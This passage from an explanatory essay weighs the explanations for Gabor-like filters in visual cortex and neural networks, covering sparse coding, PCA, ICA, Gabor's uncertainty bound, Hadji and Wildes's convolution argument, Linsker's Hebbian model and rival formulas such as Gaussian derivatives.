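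The great majority of the resulting patterns were localised, oriented and selective for one scale, although the lowest-frequency patterns spread over more of the patch. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves and they were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Olshausen and Field considered these figures reasonably close to those of simple cells. Together the patterns covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. The code left an error equal to 10 per cent of the image variance. The kurtosis of the strengths, which measures how heavy their tails are, was 20, compared with 7.0 for random patterns. The kurtosis for random patterns was well above zero, the value for a Gaussian, because the penalty makes the strengths sparse during inference whatever the patterns look like. The rise from 7 to 20 was due to patterns that suited the photographs.

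Olshausen and Field also ran the method on artificial images built from known parts. It learned single pixels from images made of a few randomly chosen pixels, gratings from images made of a few gratings, and Gabor functions from images made of a few Gabor functions. This is the best support in the study for the image-statistics view. The same penalty produced quite different patterns from different images, so the penalty alone can't explain the Gabor-like ones.

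The tiny example had five patterns for four pixels. A code with more patterns than the input has dimensions is called overcomplete, and it gives every patch many exact descriptions. These all have zero reconstruction error, so the penalty also determines which one is chosen. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied this case and its implications for V1 in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

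### Why principal component analysis gives waves instead

Principal component analysis (PCA) also describes patches as sums of patterns. It first finds the pattern along which patches vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. No other set of the same number of patterns rebuilds the patches with a smaller squared error, but on photographs PCA gives waves that extend across the whole patch.

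The principal components of photograph patches are waves because the statistics of photographs are nearly the same at every position. A photographer may point the camera slightly to the left or right, so no pixel in a patch is special. The covariance between two pixels, which measures how much they vary together, therefore depends almost entirely on the distance and direction from one to the other. Principal components are the patterns that the covariance matrix only rescales, and these are waves when the covariances depend only on that offset.

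To see why, take four pixels in a ring. Let each have variance 1, covariance 0.5 with its two neighbours and covariance 0.2 with the pixel opposite. The covariance matrix is

| | pixel 1 | pixel 2 | pixel 3 | pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| pixel 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| pixel 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| pixel 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the matrix by the flat pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 2.2 times the same pattern. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), a wave that completes one cycle around the ring, is multiplied by 0.8, and so is the same wave shifted by one pixel. The fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), is multiplied by 0.2. These four patterns are the principal components. The local pattern (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), which isn't a multiple of the original, so it can't be a component.

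The same argument works for a ring or grid of any size. Real patches have borders, and photographs have only approximately the same statistics at every position (approximate translation invariance), so the components are only approximately waves. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, found extended, oscillating components in 64 by 64 patches from ImageNet and attributed them to this approximate invariance. Because power falls with frequency, the low-frequency waves come first.

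A few of the first principal components look oriented, but Olshausen and Field warned against interpreting them as edges. A component made of one or two low-frequency waves has a direction because waves do. The pair also obtained identical-looking components from noise whose power at each frequency matched that of photographs.

Correlations miss the alignment of waves that makes an edge sharp, and Olshausen and Field argued in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that they also miss band-pass and oriented structure. Edges in natural scenes are often curved and irregular, so their waves line up only across a limited range of frequencies, which filters with bandwidths of about one to two octaves capture best. To illustrate the point about orientation, they took an image of squiggly lines and synthesised two new images from its statistics. One matched the joint statistics of every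 pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart but lost the lines, while the other matched the statistics of whole 3 by 3 blocks and recovered the local, oriented structure.

PCA compresses images by keeping the same few components for every image and discarding the rest, which removes fine detail from photographs. In a sparse code, only a few patterns are active for any one image, but every pattern is useful for some images.

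### Independent component analysis

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached similar filters with a different goal. They also modelled a patch as a sum of patterns, written x = As, where the vector x holds the pixel values, the columns of the matrix A are the patterns, and s holds their strengths, which they called causes. The task is to find, without knowing A, a matrix of filters W such that u = Wx recovers the causes. They assumed that the causes are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others.

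Independence is a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Bell and Sejnowski first whitened the patches, transforming them so that the pixels were uncorrelated and had equal variance. The covariance matrix of whitened data is a multiple of the identity matrix, so rotating the data leaves it unchanged. Rescaled PCA filters whiten the data, but so do infinitely many other sets of filters. Correlations can't distinguish between these sets, so the choice has to depend on higher-order statistics.

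The whitening step used the only symmetric whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Its filters are small spots, each with a centre one pixel wide and an opposing surround, roughly like the receptive fields of cells in the retina. The spots are as local as a filter can be and have no orientation. Bell and Sejnowski placed them at one extreme of the possible whitening filters and the waves of PCA at the other, with the independent components in between.

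To find the rotation, they passed each output uᵢ through an S-shaped curve, yᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. They then adjusted W to maximise the joint entropy of the squeezed outputs, a measure of how varied the outputs are as a group. The joint entropy equals the sum of the individual entropies minus the information that the outputs share. To raise it, the learner has to spread each output evenly over its range and reduce the overlap between outputs. The weights change in proportion to

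ΔW ∝ (I + (1 − 2y)uᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix and uᵀ is the vector u written as a row.

Bell and Sejnowski learned 144 filters from 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four natural scenes containing trees and leaves. Most of the filters were localised and oriented, but one responded to overall brightness and some were small checkerboards. The results were similar when training began from random weights or used patches that had not been whitened, but learning took much longer.

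Bell and Sejnowski's filters had mostly high spatial frequencies, whereas the sparse code covered a range of scales. The corresponding patterns in A were not localised and looked like edges running across the whole patch. A filter and its pattern can differ because the filter detects a cause and the pattern is what that cause adds to the image. When Bell and Sejnowski used the images that Olshausen had prepared, with the highest frequencies faded out, the patterns became localised Gabor-like patches at several scales. How the images were prepared accounts for part of the difference between the two studies, and it is easy to overlook because it is not part of either method's goal.

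### Why heavy tails select edges

A filter that outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability on every patch has a variance of 1. So does a filter that outputs 0 on 99 patches out of 100 and +10 or −10, with equal probability, on the remaining one. Excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the output divided by the squared variance, minus 3, is −2 for the constantly active filter and 97 for the rarely active one. The penalty ln(1 + x²) averages 0.69 per patch for the first and 0.05 for the second. For the same variance, a sparsity penalty therefore favours the heavy-tailed output.

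If two independent causes both behave like the rarely active filter, rotating them by 45 degrees gives the outputs (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These still have variance 1 and are still uncorrelated, so PCA does not favour the original causes over them. But each output is active whenever either cause is, which makes the outputs dependent, and their excess kurtosis is only 48.5. Mixing independent heavy-tailed causes always brings the result closer to a Gaussian, which is the effect behind the central limit theorem. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) sum up the consequence in *Natural Image Statistics* as "non-Gaussian is independent", and they treat sparse coding as a special case of ICA.

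For photographs, the argument explains each property of the filters. Most small regions of a scene are fairly smooth, and sharp boundaries are rare.

- A small filter is silent on smooth regions and responds strongly when a boundary crosses it. A wave that spans a large area adds up many unrelated structures. If it summed 100 independent contributions like the rarely active output, its excess kurtosis would fall from 97 to 0.97.
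- A spot filter responds to boundaries at every angle but matches only a short stretch of each. An elongated filter matches a longer stretch of boundaries at one angle, so it responds less often and more strongly.
- A filter that responds to uniform brightness would be active on nearly every patch. At the other extreme, a filter that combined too wide a range of frequencies would depend on all of them lining up, which curved and irregular edges rarely allow.

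Bell and Sejnowski measured the sparseness of filter outputs on their own patches and found an average excess kurtosis of 10.04 for ICA filters, 4.5 for spot-shaped whitening filters and 3.74 for PCA filters. Spots give a less sparse code than edges partly because a single boundary activates a whole row of spots. The PCA outputs were still far from Gaussian, probably in part because contrast varies between patches. Any filter, whatever its shape, gives small outputs on low-contrast patches and large ones on high-contrast patches, which produces heavy tails.

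Heavy tails alone are therefore not enough for a learner to favour particular filters; some filters' outputs must have heavier tails than others'. In the extreme case of an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian pattern multiplied by a random contrast, whitening gives every direction the same heavy-tailed distribution, so ICA has no basis for choosing among them. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, predicted that simple networks would also fail to learn localised filters from elliptical data despite the data's high kurtosis, and their simulations matched the prediction.

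This table shows which properties each method delivers on natural images.

| Method | Localised | Oriented | Band-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | Only in that a wave has a direction | Narrower than Gabor-like filters, close to a single frequency |
| Symmetric whitening | Yes, with a one-pixel centre | No | No, it responds across all frequencies |
| ICA, as Bell and Sejnowski used it | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but concentrated at high frequencies |
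| Sparse coding, as Olshausen and Field used it | Yes, except for the lowest frequencies | Yes | Yes, about 1.1 octaves on average |

How heavy the tails are also affects how much data a learner needs. Ricci and colleagues studied artificial data in which only one direction out of d was non-Gaussian. They proved that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs a number of samples that grows as d⁴ to find that direction, whereas the best efficient methods need about d². For a patch of 12 by 12 pixels (d = 144), d² is about 21,000 and d⁴ is about 430 million, ignoring constant factors. On real ImageNet patches, FastICA needed a number of samples that grew only as d² to find a non-Gaussian direction, which Ricci and colleagues attribute to the images' strong non-Gaussianity. This gives some support to the claim that ordinary learners will find such directions, since the search is much easier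 on photographs than in the worst case.

### How much the modeller puts in

PCA is a reasonable learning method, but its weights tend to span the whole input even when it is trained on the same photographs. Lufkin and colleagues report the same tendency in autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) trained without any added constraint, and in restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn the probabilities of their inputs. So the images alone can't determine whether the filters are localised. Critics argue that researchers obtained localised filters with sparse coding and ICA because they had already required sparsity or independence. Field had conceded in 1987 that the best code depends on its goal as well as on the images.

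This objection also applies to ICA, even though its stated goal is independence rather than sparsity. The S-shaped curve that Bell and Sejnowski chose amounts to an assumption that the causes have heavy tails, as they acknowledged. They also reported that ICA without this assumption still finds mostly heavy-tailed components, along with a few light-tailed ones. This helps answer the critics, because it means that most of the heavy tails come from the photographs.

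A second answer is that the modeller assumes very little. The sparsity penalty contains no term for position, angle or frequency, and three different penalties gave similar patterns. In Olshausen and Field's Bayesian interpretation, the penalty is a prior, an assumption about how the strengths are distributed before anyone sees a particular patch. The penalty |x| corresponds to an exponential distribution and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Researchers can check such a prior against the images, and here it seems to be a good one, since the learned patterns fitted the photographs with much sparser strengths than random patterns did.

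The distribution of filter sizes depends more on the modeller's choices than the filters' local, oriented form does. Bell and Sejnowski discuss Roland Baddeley's argument that maximising kurtosis would produce filters only two pixels wide. They accept that their own results partly support it, because very thin edge detectors dominated their set. Fading out the high frequencies beforehand gave broader patterns. Any comparison with real neurons has to allow for the effect of such choices on filter size.

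The reason for wanting sparsity has also changed. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow wrote that he had been wrong to emphasise compression. The two human optic nerves contain just over 2 million fibres, but V1 alone probably has about a billion neurons, so redundancy must rise on the way into the cortex. He thought instead that the brain should convert hidden redundancy into an explicit form, and that the best code depends enormously on its use. For example, an animal has to estimate how often things happen, which is hard when most neurons are active for most inputs. This is a reason for sparse activity, but it comes from what the animal needs to do, not from the statistics of images.

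Gabor-like filters also form in the first layer of networks that have no sparsity penalty, which is the most serious difficulty for sparse coding as a general explanation. Ricci and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet resemble those that ICA learns from the same images, and that the filters' outputs become heavy-tailed as the Gabor-like shapes form. Ordinary training apparently moves the filters towards non-Gaussian directions even though its objective doesn't explicitly reward this.

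Lufkin and colleagues studied how weights become localised in a much simpler case. Their inputs were rows of values in which neighbours were correlated, distant values were nearly independent and the statistics were the same at every position. The network had to tell apart two classes of input that differed in how far the correlations reached. They analysed a single unit that replaces negative outputs with zero, and then simulated networks of many such units. In their equation for early learning, correlations mainly limit the overall size of the weights, while the distribution of the individual input values determines whether the weights gather in one place. Gaussian values gave no localisation, and values that could only be +1 or −1 favoured it most strongly, even though their excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible.

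This result shows that localised filters can emerge without an explicit sparsity penalty, but they still depend on the data, since localisation required certain higher-order statistics. It also shows that heavy-tailed inputs are not always necessary, at least for this task. The model covers only localisation in idealised data, so it does not explain why networks trained on photographs also learn oriented, band-pass filters.

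## The view that convolution and locality explain the filters

Explanations based on sparse coding and ICA attribute Gabor-like filters to the photographs the learner is trained on. Supporters of the convolution view think the photographs matter much less. They argue that any system that must determine which spatial frequencies are present at each place in an image will arrive at such filters, because of mathematical facts that hold for every image. An older form of the argument comes from communication engineering, and Hadji and Wildes apply a newer one to convolutional networks.

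### Gabor's bound

Gabor worked on signals that vary over time, such as speech. A pure tone has an exact frequency but no particular moment at which it happens. A click has an exact moment but contains every frequency. The trade-off between these extremes applies equally to positions in an image. Let Δx be how far a function spreads in position and Δf how far it spreads in frequency. Both are standard deviations in which each position or frequency counts in proportion to the function's energy there. For any function,

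Δx · Δf ≥ 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080

Only one family of functions reaches the limit, which *From Fourier expansions to Gabor expansions* gives as

g(x) = C · exp(2πi f₀x) · exp(−s(x − x₀)²)

Here f₀ is the frequency of a wave, x₀ is the centre of a Gaussian bump, s sets how narrow the bump is, C is a constant, and i is the square root of −1. Since exp(2πi f₀x) = cos(2πf₀x) + i sin(2πf₀x), one complex function combines two ordinary filters, a cosine and a sine, each multiplied by the same Gaussian bump. Gabor proposed these functions as the elementary signals of communication because they have "the smallest product of effective duration by effective width".

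The 7 by 7 filter with σ = 2 and λ = 4 shows the numbers. If the grid did not cut it off, the complex version would have a spread across the stripes of σ/√2, or 1.41 pixels, and a frequency spread of 0.056 cycles per pixel. The product is 0.080, exactly the minimum. In 1985 John Daugman extended the bound to two dimensions:

Δx · Δy · Δu · Δv ≥ 1/(16π²) ≈ 0.0063

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies. Again the complex Gabor functions reach the limit, provided that x and y run along the filter's own axes.

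"Optimal" here means only that no other function has a smaller joint spread. Every complex Gabor function reaches this minimum, whether its bump covers half a stripe or a hundred, so the bound can't explain why simple cells and learned filters mostly have bandwidths of one to two octaves.

The result also applies to the complex function, whereas a network's first-layer filters are real-valued. The only real-valued functions that reach the limit have f₀ = 0, which makes them Gaussian blobs without stripes. The cosine filter in the example has energy around both +0.25 and −0.25 cycles per pixel, so its frequency spread is about 0.26 and the product is about 0.36, roughly four and a half times the minimum. If one counts only positive frequencies, the product is close to the minimum. How far the product exceeds the minimum thus depends on a convention, and researchers disagree about which real-valued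 function does best. To get the complex function's properties, a network needs a pair of filters a quarter of a cycle apart. The opposite-signed pairs in InceptionV1 are half a cycle apart, so they don't provide those properties.

Measurements in the visual cortex have not settled whether neurons reach the limit of 0.080. Kulikowski, Marčelja and Bishop, in *Theory of spatial position and spatial frequency relations in the receptive fields*, found that Gabor's elementary signals describe the response profiles of simple cells well. *The uncertainty principal in vision* reports that in the cat's visual cortex the width of the frequency band times the size of the receptive field equals 1.2, and interprets this as a sign of waves that cut off abruptly rather than fade as a Gaussian. The value 1.2 depends on the definitions of the two widths, so it can't be compared directly with 0.080.

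Field raised a more basic objection in 1987. He accepted Daugman's point that Gabor functions fill the space of positions and frequencies effectively, but denied that this makes them an efficient code for any particular image. He thought a Gabor code would be quite inefficient for a wide variety of images. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for a small joint spread in position and frequency, so an explanation along these lines needs a reason why a learner would move towards the bound.

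### Hadji and Wildes's argument

Hadji and Wildes look for that reason in convolution itself. Their argument starts from eigenfunctions, the inputs that an operation only rescales. For example, slide the filter (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) along a row of pixels. A flat row 1, 1, 1, 1, … comes out unchanged. The wave 1, 0, −1, 0, … comes out at half its strength, and the fastest wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, …, comes out as zero. Each wave keeps its shape. A lopsided filter would also shift the waves sideways, but for the complex wave exp(iux) a shift is just another multiplication by a number:

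∫ exp(iu(x − a)) h(a) da = exp(iux) · ∫ exp(−iua) h(a) da

The left side is the convolution of the wave with a filter h, and the right side is the same wave multiplied by a number that depends only on h and the wave's frequency u. Complex waves are therefore eigenfunctions of every convolution. The principal components of photographs are waves for the same reason, since multiplying by a covariance matrix that depends only on the offset between pixels is also a convolution.

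Any image is a sum of waves, so one can describe a convolution completely by listing what it does to each frequency. This description has no place for position, because a wave extends across the whole image. Hadji and Wildes restore position with a window w, a positive, symmetric function that is largest at its centre. At each point x they measure how much of the frequency u_c the image f contains under a window centred there:

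F(u_c, x) = ∫ f(a) w(a − x) exp(−iu_c·a) da

Apart from a phase factor, this equals the convolution of the image with the filter w(x) exp(iu_c·x), a wave multiplied by a window. In two dimensions the filter is oriented, because its weights oscillate in the direction of u_c and vary little at right angles to it. It is band-pass, because its frequency response is the window's response shifted to centre on u_c. If the window is Gaussian, the filter is a complex Gabor function.

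The argument so far is standard mathematics. Hadji and Wildes then claim that, as it learns, a convolutional network improves its representation "by spanning as much of the data as it can", and that windowed waves provide a systematic way to do so. They conclude that networks should learn such filters regardless of the images or the learning algorithm. Because the reasoning does not depend on anything specific to pixels, they also expect these filters in every convolutional layer, not only the first.

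The fact that waves are eigenfunctions of convolution doesn't explain why learned filters would resemble waves. Waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with any filter, including random weights and the blur (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). This property therefore gives no reason to prefer one filter to another, and the argument depends entirely on the claim about spanning.

A set of filters spans the possible patches if their outputs contain enough information to rebuild any patch exactly. Any set of linearly independent filters, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, does this if there are as many filters as weights per filter. For a greyscale 3 by 3 patch, nine filters that each copy a different pixel are enough, and nine filters with random weights almost certainly are too. Neither set needs to contain a Gabor filter.

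Hadji and Wildes could reply that a network often has too few filters to span everything. AlexNet's first layer has only about a quarter as many filters as each filter has weights, so it has to leave most directions out. But the best way to capture variance with a limited number of filters is PCA, and its filters depend on the images. On photographs they are extended waves, without the fading from the centre that the window is meant to produce. The small kernel of a convolutional network makes the weights outside it zero, but convolution doesn't make the weights inside it taper off or oscillate.

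### Fits to every layer of three networks

Hadji and Wildes tested their prediction about deeper layers on trained versions of the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. They fitted the windowed-wave formula, with a Gaussian window, to every learned convolutional filter, adjusting the frequency in each direction and the width of the window. They measured the misfit by the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared difference between the learned and fitted weights.

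In all layers of all three networks, most errors were below 0.1 and the bulk were below 0.01. In AlexNet's first layer, the median error was under 0.04 and 95 per cent of errors were under 0.15. In its later layers, the median was under 0.02 and 95 per cent were under 0.04. The first layers of ResNet50 and VGG16 had larger errors than AlexNet's, and VGG16's were the largest. From the second layer on, both networks had errors similar to AlexNet's. The worst-fitting filters were nearly flat or had no visible structure, and Hadji and Wildes regard these as failures of learning.

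To show how small an error of 0.04 is, they added random noise to an exact windowed wave. Noise of about 6 per cent of the filter's range produced that error. They also displayed the AlexNet filter with the median error in each layer, and all of these filters were visibly oriented.

These results are much weaker support than they seem, mainly because RMS error scales with the weights. Multiplying a filter by 0.1 leaves its shape unchanged but reduces its error by a factor of ten. Hadji and Wildes do not report rescaling the weights to a common size before comparing errors across layers, or say how they set the overall strength of the fitted filter. If they did not rescale the weights, a low error in a deep layer could simply mean that the weights there are small. A fit that predicted zero for every weight would have an error equal to the RMS size of the weights. AlexNet's initial random weights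 had a standard deviation of 0.01, so this fit would have an error of about 0.01 on an untrained layer. The comparison with 6 per cent noise applies only to learned filters whose weights are about as large as those of the exact filter that Hadji and Wildes perturbed.

The small size of many filters is another problem. AlexNet's filters are 3 by 3 from the third layer on, and VGG16's are 3 by 3 in every layer, so each has nine values per input channel. The fitted formula, a windowed wave, has at least four adjustable numbers, including its overall strength. A linear formula with four adjustable numbers accounts on average for 4/9 (44 per cent) of the variation in nine random weights, but only about 3 per cent of the variation in 121 random weights, the number in one channel of an AlexNet first-layer filter. The windowed wave isn't linear, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a good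 fit to nine values means less than a good fit to 121.

Flexibility alone doesn't explain all the results. VGG16 has the smallest first-layer filters of the three networks but the largest first-layer errors, the opposite of what one would expect if small filters were simply easy to fit. Hadji and Wildes suggest that filter size is responsible but don't explain how. Differences in the size of the weights could also be responsible. Dividing each error by the size of the filter's weights, and fitting untrained filters of the same dimensions as a control, would help to separate these explanations. Showing that the wave in the Gabor formula matters would also require a comparison with rival formulas, such as derivatives of a Gaussian.

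Given these problems, the first layer of AlexNet is the most informative case. Its filters are large, and the fit is reasonably good by the noise comparison if the weights are on the right scale. But nobody disputed that this layer contains Gabor-like filters, and an image-based explanation predicts them too. The evidence from deeper layers was supposed to distinguish the two views, but it is too weak to do so.

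### Linsker's network, which received only noise

*From basic network principles to neural architecture* (Linsker, 1986), which Hadji and Wildes also cite, gives a better reason to doubt that images are necessary. It describes a simulated network of several layers in which oriented cells formed although the first layer received only random activity. Macaques have orientation-selective cells at birth, so a mechanism that needs no images would be useful to biologists.

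Linsker (1990) explained the process in a later review, *Perceptual Neural Organization*. Each cell receives connections from a neighbourhood of cells in the layer before it. Under a Hebbian rule, a connection grows when the cells at its two ends tend to be active together. Activity in the first layer is random and uncorrelated. Centre-surround cells, which prefer spots, form from this activity, and their output feeds another layer. Depending on the radius of the neighbourhood and how much correlation a connection needs in order to grow, that layer can develop oriented cells or more centre-surround cells.

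The correlations that drive this learning can't come from the input, so they must come from the wiring. Neighbouring cells in the second layer receive many of the same connections, so their activity is correlated. *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity* (Davey, Grayden and Burkitt, 2022) derives how the number of shared inputs falls with the distance d between two cells. If the density of connections falls off as a Gaussian with radius σ, the expected number is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). Cells a distance σ apart therefore share about 61 per cent as many inputs as cells at the same place, falling to 14 per cent at 2σ and 1 per cent at 3σ. As a result, the noise that reaches the third layer is smooth, and nearby values resemble each other much as neighbouring pixels in a photograph do.

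MacKay and Miller, in *Analysis of Linsker's Simulations of Hebbian rules*, worked out which pattern of weights then grows. They analysed the step from the second layer to the third, where Linsker had also found simple oriented patterns. Averaged over many inputs, the weight wᵢ of a cell's connection i changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = k₁ + Σⱼ (Qᵢⱼ + k₂)wⱼ

Here Qᵢⱼ is the covariance between the inputs at connections i and j. The constants k₁ and k₂ control the average weight, and each weight stops at a fixed positive or negative limit. Certain patterns of weights keep their shape as they grow, each at its own exponential rate. If the process starts from small random weights, the fastest-growing pattern tends to dominate by the time the weights reach their limits. The table gives the growth rates, in arbitrary units, for the neighbourhood sizes that Linsker mostly used.

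| Pattern of weights | k₂ = 0 | k₂ = −3, Linsker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of one sign | 2.26 | −17.8 |
| Two lobes of opposite sign, side by side | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centre of one sign, surround of the other | 0.41 | 0.66 |

With k₂ = 0, the cell becomes a featureless blob that responds to overall brightness. A strongly negative k₂ suppresses that pattern, and the two-lobed pattern, which detects an edge, grows fastest. If the two-lobed and centre-surround patterns start equally strong, the two-lobed one is about 30 times stronger after ten units of time. Nothing in the rule favours any angle, so the random starting weights determine the orientation. Raising k₁ gives the centre-surround pattern a head start, and within a certain range of values that pattern dominates instead.

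Linsker's model shows that oriented filters can form without images, but only with particular constants and much built-in structure. The modeller confines each cell's connections to a neighbourhood before learning starts. Its exact shape seems to matter less, since MacKay and Miller found that a flat density of connections gives qualitatively the same patterns as a Gaussian one. The wiring between the first two layers turns noise into smooth activity. The learning rule also needs negative weights, and the constants k₁ and k₂ to control the balance between positive and negative weights. MacKay and Miller warn that both the negative weights and the constants may be biologically problematic.

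The two-lobed pattern also differs somewhat from a Gabor filter. It has the form of the first derivative of a Gaussian, x·exp(−r²/2R), where x is the distance across the edge, r is the distance from the centre and R sets the size. It is localised and oriented, and it does not respond to uniform brightness. It is only loosely band-pass. The formula gives at least half the peak response over about 2.6 octaves, compared with 1.1 for the worked Gabor filter and one to two for most simple cells. The model would need other ingredients to produce more than one light and one dark stripe.

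The analysis repairs Hadji and Wildes's argument in one respect. Confining the connections to a neighbourhood produces localised patterns, some of them oriented, instead of the waves that the covariance would otherwise give. In this model a cell's weights become an eigenfunction because the Hebbian rule tends to increase the variance of the cell's output. Hadji and Wildes do not explain why the same would happen in a network that learns by reducing its classification errors.

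But the simulation is poor evidence for convolution as the cause. Linsker's cells each develop their own weights instead of sharing one filter, and neighbouring cells can come to prefer different angles. The cells do all receive smoothly correlated input from a restricted neighbourhood. Photographs also provide smooth correlations, so the same mechanism could operate in an animal after birth, with images in place of the noise. The wiring also affects which angles the cells prefer. Davey and colleagues showed that if the density of cells in the first layer changes with distance from the centre of the visual field, third-layer cells tend to prefer lines that point towards the centre, as cells in V1 do.

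### Arguments from symmetry

A system that recognises objects should give the same answer wherever an object appears in the image, and waves can be derived directly from this requirement. On a ring of pixels, the requirement is that the magnitude of a filter's response stays the same however the image shifts around the ring. Shifting the image one way has the same effect on the response as shifting the filter the other way. The magnitude therefore stays the same for every possible image only if shifting the filter multiplies it by a complex number of magnitude 1, and the only filters with that property are complex waves.

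On a ring of four pixels, one such filter is (1, i, −1, −i). A single bright pixel gives a response of 1, i, −1 or −i, depending on its position, and all four have size 1. The real wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1, 0, −1 and 0, so it does not respond to the pixel at half of the positions. This is another reason for pairing a cosine filter with a sine filter. Similar results hold for other groups of transformations, such as rotations, which have their own equivalents of Fourier waves.

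By itself, the argument gives waves that cover the whole image, not localised filters. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat's theory of scattering networks gives a reason for using shorter waves. Real objects are slightly stretched and bent as well as shifted, and waves that extend across the whole image are very sensitive to these changes. A wave with a period of 4 pixels completes 56 cycles across a 224-pixel image. If an object with matching stripes shrinks by 2 per cent, its stripes complete about 57 cycles over that distance, and the original wave hardly responds to them. A 7-pixel filter spans fewer than two cycles, so the same change barely affects it. To treat all scales alike, the filters' windows should grow in proportion to the wavelength. The resulting filters, called wavelets, can be Gabor-like functions with the same number of stripes at every scale.

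A scattering network convolves the image with a set of wavelets, takes the magnitude of each complex response and averages the magnitudes over a region, which makes them insensitive to small shifts. It also applies wavelets to the unaveraged magnitudes to recover some of the detail that averaging loses. Hadji and Wildes cite the version by Joan Bruna and Mallat as a design that specifies oriented band-pass filters in every layer to capture invariances. The designers choose these filters rather than training them. The theory therefore gives good reasons for an engineer to use Gabor-like filters, and possibly for evolution to favour them, but doesn't show that training will find them. An ordinary network can also become insensitive to shifts and distortions in its many later layers, so its first layer need not do so.

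Symmetry doesn't clearly favour the convolution view over the image-statistics view either, because a learner can pick up the symmetry from the statistics of photographs, as PCA does without convolution. Sparse coding, ICA and the networks that Lufkin and colleagues simulated learned localised filters without convolution, so it is evidently not necessary. Hadji and Wildes claim that it is sufficient, but Olshausen and Field's controls, in which the learned patterns changed with the images, are a reason for caution.

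## The view that "Gabor-like" covers several different things

The image-statistics view and the convolution view disagree about what causes Gabor-like filters, but both assume that there is one thing to explain. A sceptic can reject that assumption, because people usually identify these filters by eye or by fitting a formula, and two filters can look alike for unrelated reasons. Similarly, jadeite and nephrite look much the same and are both sold as jade, but they have different chemical compositions.

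### Rival formulas

Vision scientists have never settled on one formula for simple cells. Lindeberg's *Direction and speed selectivity properties for spatio-temporal receptive fields* (2025) lists studies that used Gabor functions, starting in 1980, and others that used derivatives of a Gaussian, starting in 1984. Parker, Hawken and Blakemore (1987) proposed a third model, a sum of several differences of Gaussians, for neurons in the primate visual cortex. The log-Gabor function, which Field tried on his photographs, is a fourth.

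In the table, B is the bump exp(−x′²/2σ² − y′²/2τ²), where x′ runs across the stripes and y′ along them. The distance from the centre is r, and f is spatial frequency.

| Template | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor function | B · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ) | Any number of stripes, in any phase |
| Gaussian derivative of order m | B differentiated m times along x′; for m = 2, proportional to (x′²/σ² − 1) · B | m + 1 stripes |
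| Difference of Gaussians | k₁ exp(−r²/2r₁²) − k₂ exp(−r²/2r₂²), with r₁ smaller than r₂ | A round spot with an opposing ring and no orientation |
| Log-Gabor function | Response to frequency f: exp(−(ln(f/f₀))²/2s²) | No response to uniform brightness, however wide the band |

Differences of Gaussians are also the usual model for cells in the retina. They form an oriented filter only when several are combined, for example in a row.

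The Gaussian derivatives are the most serious rivals. Their bandwidth changes in steps with the order m. By the formula, orders one to four keep at least half of their peak response over about 2.6, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2 octaves. A Gabor function can have any bandwidth, so it is a more flexible template. Lindeberg (2013) reports in *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* that Richard Young showed that derivatives up to order four model receptive fields in cats and monkeys well. Lindeberg prefers the derivatives mainly on theoretical grounds. He derives them, without training images, from the requirement that a visual system should treat objects alike at different positions, distances and viewing angles.

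Stork and Wilson (1990) argued in *Do Gabor functions provide appropriate descriptions of visual cortical receptive fields?* that the Gabor function owed its popularity to a mistake. According to Lindeberg's summary, they object that only complex Gabor functions reach Gabor's bound, and these can't describe a single receptive field. Among real functions, they say, Gaussian derivatives do best. They add that other functions, including Gaussian derivatives, fitted data from perception experiments and from neurons better in many cases.

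The last point matters most here, because a formula can describe neurons well whether or not it is optimal. If some cells are best described by one formula and some by another, the sceptic can argue that no single shape recurs. But "in many cases" does not specify how large or consistent the advantage was, and Lindeberg advocates the rival model. Azzopardi and Petkov also claimed in the title of a 2012 paper that their model of a simple cell, which relies on input from the relay between eye and cortex, outperforms the Gabor function. But a model with a different structure can perform better even if the cells do not fall into several groups.

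A defender of the single category can also point out that the formulas differ little over the relevant range. A second derivative of a Gaussian has three stripes. The Gabor function that fits it best has a Gaussian envelope about 1.5σ wide and a wavelength of about 4.1σ, where σ is the width of the derivative's Gaussian. The two shapes have a correlation of about 0.995, so the Gabor function accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in the derivative's weights. A sine-phase Gabor function can match a first derivative as closely as one likes if its wavelength is long enough. Real filters differ from either formula much more than the formulas differ from each other. The formulas differ clearly only for filters with many stripes. A bandwidth of half an octave, for example, would need a derivative of order greater than 20.

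So if Gaussian derivatives fit the filters better than Gabor functions do, that counts against the exact Gabor formula but not, by itself, against a category of localised, oriented, band-pass filters. A rough description can still pick out a real category. Naturalists, for example, could recognise sparrows, and describe them in ways that allowed for odd individuals, long before anyone could say what made them a species.

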